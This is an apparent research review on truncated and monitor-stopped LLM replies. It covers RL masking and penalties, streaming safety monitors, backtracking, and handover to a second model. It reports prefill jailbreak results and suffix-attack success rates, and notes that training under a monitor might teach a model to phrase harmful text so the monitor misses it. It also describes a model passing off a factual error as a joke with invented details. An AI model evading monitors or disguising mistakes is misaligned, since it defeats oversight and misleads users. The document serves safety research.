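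*DAPO* tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME. The basic method scored 30. Masking replies that hit the limit, which the paper calls overlong filtering, raised the score to 36, and an unrelated change raised it to 38. Adding a gradual penalty for length, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480, brought it to 41. The paper added the changes one after another, so the last three-point gain doesn't show what the penalty would achieve alone.

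Later studies disagree about masking. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with penalising at four length limits. At 8,000 tokens, about 30% of replies were cut at the start of training, and masking clearly helped. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, penalising worked better, scoring 71.4 on the 2024 AIME against 70.2 for masking.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found much the same pattern and examined the cut replies to explain it. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many were sensible reasoning that had run out of space. With 20,000, more of them were repetitive text that would never have ended. Penalizing sensible reasoning for being cut off gives the model a misleading signal, but penalizing endless repetition is reasonable. Masking did help endings in one way, by reducing the share of cut replies that were stuck repeating themselves.

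Masking also removes the pressure to be brief. *UloRL* (2025) reports that replies quickly grew longer under masking, so its developers scored cut replies as wrong instead. In *VL Norm* (2025), masking produced the longest replies of the methods compared and didn't improve the results. The gradual penalty didn't improve results there either, because it made replies so short that the model explored too little.

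The same question arises if a monitor runs during training. Suppose a scoring program gives a medication answer 1 if it includes a warning and 0.7 if it doesn't. The monitor stops 20% of the answers with a warning and none of the others. If a stop counts as −1, answers with a warning average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the model learns to leave the warning out. If the software masks stopped answers, the remaining answers with a warning still average 1, and the model learns to include it. But when the monitor correctly stops harmful replies, the developer wants the penalty. So the choice depends on how often the monitor is wrong on the training questions, which may differ greatly from its error rate in ordinary use.

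### When masking makes the cuts more frequent

Some training methods use a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a reply will get, and then favour replies that do better than predicted. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of leaving cut-off replies out of both the model's training and the critic's.

Let R be the reward, s the prompt, and C the event that the reply is complete. A critic trained on all replies learns the average reward E[R | s], while one trained only on complete replies learns E[R | s, C]. Zhou and colleagues proved that if the second critic is accurate, training maximises the average reward among complete replies, so how many replies are complete no longer matters directly.

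The two goals can rank models in opposite orders. In a made-up example, model A completes 90% of its replies, and those average a reward of 0.6. Model B completes only 20%, and those average 0.8. If unfinished replies count as zero, A averages 0.54 across all replies and B averages 0.16, but this kind of training would favor B.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they left truncated replies out of training for both the model and the critic, the reward among complete replies rose, but the share of truncated replies approached 100%. Without any filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. The best of the three approaches left truncated replies out of the model's training but kept them in the critic's, so the critic still learned that some kinds of reply tend to go unfinished. Even that run had a sudden drop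 near step 160.

The proof doesn't depend on what cuts the replies off, so it should also apply to a monitor that stops replies during training. If a team excluded the stopped replies from both networks' training and from its charts, it could see quality rise while the monitor stopped more and more replies.

### Timeouts and real endings

The distinction between ending and being stopped predates today's chatbots. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied simulated robots and simple games in which a clock ends each attempt. They argue that the right way to treat a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task or only a training convenience.

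If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one game, a grid has a large reward in one corner and a small one in another, the agent loses a point with each move, and an attempt lasts three steps. An agent without a clock always heads for the nearest reward, even when it can't get there in time, whereas an agent with a clock stays where it is in those cases. In another task, a simulated one-legged robot with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain some distance.

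That would be a terrible habit if the robot had to keep moving. When the limit is only a convenience, Pardo and colleagues have the training estimate what would have come next. The value v that the agent learns for its current position moves towards this target:

- r, if the task really ended
- r + γ · v(s′) otherwise, including when time ran out

Here r is the latest reward, s′ is the next position, v(s′) is the future reward expected from there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. With this rule, the hopping robot trained on attempts of 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million steps.

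Applied to replies, the second rule would score a fragment by how the full reply would probably have turned out. If a critic predicts after sentence 9 that a medication answer will earn 0.8, a false stop there would score 0.8 rather than −1. This seems fairer than a penalty and more informative than masking, but the critic would have to be good at judging fragments. The critic would be least reliable where the monitor always stops replies, because it would have no complete ones to learn from.

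The first approach has some appeal if the finished model will work under the same monitor, because stops are then part of its task. A model that learned where stops are likely might put the warning in the first sentence. But it might also learn to word harmful text so that the monitor doesn't react, which is a good reason to be careful with this kind of training.

### Harmful beginnings used on purpose

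Some researchers deliberately train on harmful fragments. Qi and colleagues noticed that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. When they supplied the first 10 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 51.5% of cases, although it refused nearly all the same requests when it wrote the beginning itself. One cause is that the training data contains few replies that start with a harmful answer and then refuse. People don't write such examples, and a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces them.

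The researchers therefore made their own examples. Each one combined a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The training reduced

−log P(r | x, h<sub>≤k</sub>)

so the model learned to write the refusal after the harmful beginning, but not the beginning itself. In half of the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. Only 256 of these examples were needed, along with ordinary questions to keep the model useful.

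| Harmful tokens already written | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training slightly lowered the model's score on a test of general usefulness, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The training also helped against other attacks, though less. One such attack, which adds a specially computed string of characters to the request, succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a method with a similar aim that works while the model is writing, rather than through its training data.

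Qi and colleagues give an example of this recovery in which the refusal begins right after the first step of the instructions, with no full stop between them. They point out that such text isn't coherent and that nobody would write it naturally. A smoother version might first acknowledge that the answer shouldn't have started that way.

Transcripts of correctly stopped replies could supply harmful beginnings for training, since they show where real models go wrong. A developer could mask the fragment and add the refusal that should have followed. But when most stops are false alarms, adding a refusal to every fragment would mostly teach the model to break off harmless answers. The fragment about paracetamol, for example, needs the missing warning instead of a refusal. A person or another model would have to decide how each fragment should end.

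### Checking evaluation data for cuts

Cuts can also distort the tests that developers use to compare models. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) show a good way to check for this. They asked 18 models 10,023 questions about videos. When the models got all the clues in one list, they kept 97.0% of the accuracy they had with the clues in a paragraph. When they got one clue per turn, they kept only 75.2%.

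Length limits could have produced part of that gap by cutting replies in the longer conversations. So the researchers counted every reply that ended with the finish reason "length", separately for each model, each way of presenting the clues, and the middle and final turns. Cuts occurred in 848 of the 180,414 conversations (0.47%), and were actually more common when the clues came in a list (0.83%). When the researchers repeated the analysis using only questions without any cuts, the gap was 21.9 points.

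Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B accounted for more than half of the 848 conversations, which made the breakdown by model useful. Without the questions affected by cuts, its gap shrank from 18.2 to 17.2 points, while that of Qwen3.5-9B grew from 20.8 to 22.7. Such changes partly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. Removing questions can also introduce bias if the hardest ones produce the longest replies.

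*TAF-MED* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who want to treat themselves, follows a similar plan. Its researchers recorded each reply's stop reason, kept truncated replies in the main analysis, and repeated the analysis without them to see whether the models' ranking changed.

Without stored stop reasons, researchers have to guess which replies were cut. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) counted a reply as cut if its length came within 8 tokens of the limit. When two of the models were later run again with stop reasons recorded, this rule was right for 998 of 1,000 replies. The rule would not work for cuts made by a monitor, which can stop a reply at any length. Looking for missing punctuation, as in the study of English and Norwegian, would catch some of these cuts but miss any at the end of a sentence. Researchers studying monitor cuts therefore have to save the stop reason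 when the reply is made, along with the policy category if the service provides one, so that they can check whether some subjects lost more replies than others.

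## Tests of alternatives to a bare cut

Instead of stopping mid-sentence and leaving the fragment, a service can check larger pieces of text before showing them, have the model repair the reply, or let a second model finish it. Researchers have tested all three, but they mostly measured how much harmful text gets through and how long users wait, not what readers conclude from the result.

### Checking whole sentences before release

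Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a monitor that checks a reply sentence by sentence. A hidden buffer collects tokens until a sentence is complete. The monitor then checks the question and the reply up to that point, and the service shows the new sentence only if it passes. The model writes the next sentence during this check, so the displayed text stays about a sentence behind.

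This overlap keeps the delay short. Yu and colleagues simulated it with recorded replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds to the reply. When the checks ran while the model was writing, only the last one added any delay, so the reply took 36 milliseconds longer at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model wrote faster than the monitor could check, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The user also has to wait for a whole sentence before seeing the first word, which takes a quarter of a second for a piece of average length at 40 tokens per second.

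The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which judges every token.

| Test set | Harmful replies caught within two sentences: SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Harmless replies flagged: SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
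| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |
| Average | 90.5% | 69.6% | 7.4% | 9.3% |

SentGuard was faster on all five sets, but it flagged slightly more harmless replies on two of them. Its large lead on StreamSafe is less impressive because Yu and colleagues built that set and trained SentGuard on the same kind of data. With training on partial replies, SentGuard caught 88.7% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest within two sentences, compared with 61.3% for a version trained only on complete replies.

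The two sentences are counted from the start of the reply, not from the first harmful sentence. If SentGuard flags the second sentence, the user has already read the first, which may have been harmful. So the figures don't show how much harmful text reached the screen.

Checking whole sentences doesn't prevent the cut from removing the exception in the paracetamol answer, which comes long after the "yes". The fragment may even mislead more people, because it always ends with a complete sentence.

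### Withholding the chunk that completes a violation

SentGuard's judgements are statistical, but software can check some simple rules exactly. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, studied rules that each consist of two text patterns. A reply breaks a rule once both have appeared anywhere in it. A monitor reads each chunk before the service sends it. If the chunk would complete a violation, the monitor withholds it and the reply ends there.

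Frost's monitor records how much of each pattern has matched so far, so it reads every character only once. The obvious alternative is to store the text and search all of it again whenever a chunk arrives, but that work grows with the square of the reply's length. Frost proved that the two methods always make the same decision, up to and including the first block, however the text is divided into chunks.

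The proof goes chunk by chunk. Let x<sub>j</sub> be the text up to and including chunk j, and let F(x<sub>j</sub>) be the first rule on the list that this text breaks, if any. Suppose both monitors have released everything before chunk j. The stored progress gives the same result for each pattern as a fresh search of x<sub>j</sub> would. Both monitors therefore compute the same F(x<sub>j</sub>), so either both release the chunk or both withhold it.

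In all 101,653 test cases, the method's implementations in two programming languages gave the same results as the full search. With 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, the new monitor took 30 milliseconds in total and the full search took 97. With chunks of 512 characters, the full search was faster, taking 12 milliseconds to the monitor's 29. A reader would not notice either delay.

However, the proof concerns a monitor that searches all the text *so far*. A service that holds back the whole reply until it is finished can reach a different decision, as one of Frost's examples shows. The rule forbids the words "color" and "shape" in the same reply, and the text arrives in four chunks:

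| Chunk | Text so far | "color" found? | "shape" found? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | Yes, for now | No | Release |
| "s " | colors | No | No | Release |
| "color " | colors color | Yes | No | Release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | Yes | Yes, for now | Withhold |

The model might have been about to write "shapes", which the rule allows. A service that waited for the whole reply would have delivered it, and so would Frost's monitor if "shapes" had arrived in one chunk. In Schneider's terms, later text can repair this violation, so no halting monitor can enforce the rule exactly, and Frost's monitor enforces a slightly stricter rule.

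The method only works for patterns that software can match character by character, so it misses paraphrases and lookalike letters from other alphabets. Frost, whose company sells a product that uses the monitor, doesn't claim that it detects harmful text in general. The monitor also can't take back text that the service has already sent. For example, with a rule that pairs "paracetamol" with "overdose", it would withhold the warning but leave the "yes" on the screen.

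### Letting the model delete its own text

A model can also abandon a reply that has gone wrong and start again. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained two models to write a reset token after an unsafe beginning, followed by a new reply. Software deletes the token and everything before it from the final reply, but the model still has that text in its context while it writes the new one, which can help it produce a safer answer.

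Showing the models examples of resets had little effect, and Llama-3-8B used the reset on only 0.2% of the safety prompts. Zhang and colleagues then used pairs of replies to train the models to prefer a useful reset over a harmful reply, and a harmless reply over a needless reset. After this training, Llama-3-8B used the reset on 49.9% of the prompts, and 1.5% of its replies were harmful, compared with 5.2% for a model trained without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the share of harmful replies fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. The method also reduced the success rate of attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the reply, from 85.0% to 2.6% for Llama-3-8B.

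Many of the resets were unnecessary. In one case, the model declined to write a guide to spreading fake news, reset, and declined again in different words. On the safety prompts, resets delayed the first word of the final reply by about a second on average and reduced useful output per second by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this delay and slowdown while keeping safety similar. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

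These figures hold only if users never see the deleted text. But a reset can come at any point while a reply is streaming, so the service has to either hold back the whole reply or retract text that users may already have read.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by deleting less. Their models write a command to go back a certain number of tokens, then continue from the last safe point. The service holds the newest tokens in a small buffer so it can remove a bad passage before it reaches the screen. If the passage is longer than the buffer, the user still sees part of it disappear.

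During training, a separate model judged each reply and gave it a score:

| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrote a reply with no violation | +1 |
| Deleted a violation and continued safely, coherently and usefully | +1 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in place | −1 |

In tests, models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families gave harmful answers to 1% to 2% of harmful requests, down from 24% to 28%. Their scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. When Sel and colleagues prevented one model from deleting text mid-reply, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 7%, so late repairs matter too. They also tested circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when it is about to write something harmful. With circuit breakers, models still answered 17% to 21% of the harmful requests,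 and they produced incoherent text when the method was triggered.

A mistaken deletion could be worse than a false stop. If the model deletes the overdose warning and goes on to advise on storing the tablets, the answer looks complete and has a normal stop reason. Neither the reader nor any software can tell that the warning is missing. The scoring discourages such deletions, but Sel and colleagues didn't measure how often the models delete harmless text. They measured attacks and general ability.

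Both methods keep the deleted passage in the model's context while the model finishes the reply. Neither study tested how the passage affects later turns if the application keeps it in the conversation record.

Going back and generating again didn't work as an alternative to stopping in a system described in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026). The system withheld a flagged piece of video, returned to the state before it and generated the piece again while steering away from the harmful content. Video models work differently from language models, but the result is a reason to test each kind of repair before relying on it.

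### Warning the model while it is still drafting

A monitor can flag what is wrong and leave the repair to the model. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for computer code in *SecReason*. They found that reasoning models usually draft a program in their notes, then copy much of it into the answer. For five of the six models they examined, over 73% of the delivered lines were already in a draft. On average, the models wrote another 203 to 6,028 tokens of notes after the draft, which leaves time to fix it before anyone sees it.

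SecReason checks each statement in the draft as soon as it is complete. When a function or block of code ends, it also looks for problems that span several statements. If it finds a known kind of security flaw, it interrupts the model, inserts a short warning into the notes and lets the model continue.

In one example, a model had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. Its notes correctly listed "#" and "?" as characters that make a prefix invalid, but its code checked only for slashes and empty text. An attacker could enter "evil.com#" and redirect the request to another site. The model reread its draft and missed the gap. With SecReason's warning, it fixed the code before delivering it.

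Han and colleagues tested the repairs with two models, on tasks where they had produced insecure code without help. The share of runs that delivered secure, working code rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%, depending on the model and the test set. The method used fewer tokens than repairing the finished code. It also broke working code less often after false alarms, because the model could check the warning and keep its draft.

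This avoids the main problem with false stops, which is that nobody can object to the monitor's decision before it takes effect. It might work for other text if the model drafts its answer in its notes and the warning is specific. But software can check a program for known flaws and then test the repaired version, while no such test exists for most advice. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues also found that models sometimes treat information inserted into their notes as unreliable, so a vague warning might not help.

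### Correcting text that the user has already read

Once text is on the screen, the model can continue from it or correct it. The closest experiment is in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), on smartwatches and smart glasses, where users would otherwise wait seconds for a reply from a distant server. A tiny model on the device wrote the first few words immediately, and a much larger model then continued the reply, often mid-sentence. The larger model couldn't change the opening because the user had already seen it.

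The larger model had to correct longer openings more often, from 3.7% of four-word openings to 8.4% of eight-word ones and 16.4% of sixteen-word ones. With the best tiny model and the largest continuing model, coherence across the join, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5, fell from 4.41 for the shortest openings to 4.07 for the longest. A monitor's cut usually leaves much more than sixteen words, but a longer fragment isn't necessarily harder to continue, because a capable model makes fewer mistakes than a tiny one.

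Cheng and colleagues gave the larger model three sets of instructions for dealing with a bad opening:

- For an explicit correction, it starts a new line with "Correction:" and gives the right information in one sentence.
- For a natural recovery, it writes a bridging sentence of at most twelve words and moves on without explaining the mistake.
- For a humorous recovery, it treats the mistake as a deliberate joke.

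Fifteen volunteers ranked the results and liked natural recovery best and explicit correction least. Nobody tested what the volunteers believed after reading the replies. People may prefer a style because it hides something, as with the vague replies that Zheng and colleagues studied.

If the visible text is accurate but unfinished, continuing it seamlessly doesn't mislead readers about the subject. In the paracetamol answer, the model can simply add the missing exception. A "Correction" heading would wrongly suggest that the "yes" was false for everyone. The reply should still disclose, perhaps in a label, that a second model wrote part of it.

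If the visible text is false, it needs an obvious correction, because a reader might notice only the false claim. In one reply, the tiny model wrote that Seattle had about 37 million people, and the larger model corrected this to 749,000. If the larger model had moved smoothly on to the city's growth instead, the reply would have been coherent, but the error would have gone uncorrected.

The humorous version is the least honest because it can present a real mistake as a joke. In one example, the tiny model called TFLite Micro a company, though it is a software framework. The larger model finished the sentence with invented details about spacecraft sensors, then added that it was "just kidding".

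An honest correction can still sound natural, though. In the same example, the natural version began with "Wait, that's not right" and explained that TFLite Micro isn't a company. This was as clear as the formal correction, even though the natural version's instructions discouraged saying that anything was wrong. For a service that continues cut replies, the best instruction is probably to correct false statements in ordinary language and simply continue from true ones.

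### What changes when a second model takes over

Anthropic's fallback model also continues a partial reply if the service is streaming it. In a user study by Cheng and colleagues, people compared replies that a tiny model began and a larger model finished with replies written entirely by the larger model. They rated the two as equally good in 49.3% of judgements, preferred the joint reply in 28.0% and preferred the larger model's reply in 22.7%. Readers therefore don't necessarily notice or mind a change of model within a sentence. But the tiny model had stopped at a word limit, not because a monitor had objected to its text.

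A handover can also affect later turns. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every reply in a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. They tried all combinations of nine models and compared each result with a conversation that the second model had written alone. If s<sub>A→B</sub> is the score when model B takes over from model A, the effect of the switch is

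Δ<sub>A→B</sub> = average of (s<sub>A→B</sub> − s<sub>B→B</sub>)

A negative value means B did worse after A's replies than after its own. Each combination had 200 conversations from each of two tests.

In Multi-IF, where users add instructions over three turns, switching models changed the share of conversations that met every instruction by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The largest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the first replies and GPT-5-nano the last. Part of such a gain is almost automatic, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes in the early turns. In CoQA, where users ask a series of questions about a passage, switching changed scores by no more than about 4 points on a 100-point scale. About a quarter of the switches in each test had a statistically clear effect.

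The CoQA results are more relevant to fragments. The second model could read the passage, but it sometimes stayed consistent with the first model's answers instead of checking them. A second model that receives a wrong "yes" might stay consistent with it too. Switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference on CoQA, but on Multi-IF GPT-5-nano scored about 10 points higher after replies by larger GPT-5 models. Switching can therefore affect performance even when both models come from the same company.

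Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and testing likely pairs of models in advance on old conversations. If two models wrote one reply, the record would also need to show where the second took over, as Anthropic's marker does. In their tests, models always took over after a complete reply, so the effect of a mid-reply handover on later turns remains unmeasured.

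### Why a service might still prefer a bare cut

Stopping a reply is fast and simple because the service only has to close the stream. Every repair produces new text, which could also be harmful and needs checking.

Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence of this risk. They gave their system 80 requests that it shouldn't answer. The tiny model explicitly refused 31. Of the other 49 replies, the larger model steered 33 to something harmless but did not do so for the remaining 16.

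Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful replies, and a second model continues each caught reply harmfully a third of the time. With a bare cut, 5% of harmful replies get past the monitor. If nobody checks the continuations, another 95% × 1/3, or about 32%, end up harmful. If the same monitor checks the continuations and misses 5% of the harmful ones, the total is about 6.6%. The real figure would probably be higher, because a monitor that makes an error on a subject once is likely to do so again. For help with biological weapons, even a small increase may be unacceptable, and a service can reasonably choose a bare cut.

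But this argument supports stopping, not leaving the fragment unexplained. The system could delete the fragment or add a fixed notice that the answer is incomplete and may be missing exceptions. Neither requires a model to generate more text or a monitor to check it. The case for letting a model finish under supervision is much stronger for medical questions, where most stops may be false alarms and the missing sentence may be the important one.

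The table compares the methods. "Not measured" means none of these studies tested the point, and any text after that label is a prediction based on how the method works.

| Method | Harmful text shown | Added delay | Risk of a misleading fragment | Clarity of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare cut, text shown immediately | Everything before the stop, often several words too many | Almost none | Not measured; high if an exception comes late | Not measured; poor without a note |
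| Checking whole sentences | Sentences that passed; amount of harmful text not measured | 36 ms at usual speeds, plus the wait for the first sentence | Not measured; the fragment looks finished | Not measured; the model may be a sentence ahead of the screen |
| Withholding the completing chunk | No completed match for a listed rule; other harm not measured | About 30 ms over 16,384 characters | Not measured; high if a rule matches warnings | Not measured; good if only released text is stored |
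| Starting again after a reset | 1.5% of Llama-3-8B's final replies harmful; more if deleted text was visible | About 1 second on safety prompts; much longer if the service holds the whole reply | Not measured; low, since the reply is complete | Not measured; deleted text may remain in the model's context |
| Deleting only the bad passage | 1–2% of harmful requests answered | Not measured for the buffer | Not measured; a lost warning would leave no trace | Not measured; deleted text may remain in the model's context |
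| Warning the model during its draft | None of the draft; 72.8–98.1% of repaired runs secure and working | Fewer tokens than later repair; waiting time not measured | Not measured; low, since the answer is complete | Not measured; good if the warning stays in the notes |
| Second model continues smoothly | The fragment, plus any harmful continuation | Not measured after a monitor's stop | Not measured; low if the fragment is true, high if it is false | Not measured; needs a marker between authors |
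| Second model corrects openly | The fragment, plus any harmful continuation | Not measured after a monitor's stop | Not measured; low for people who read on | Not measured; the mistake and its correction both remain |
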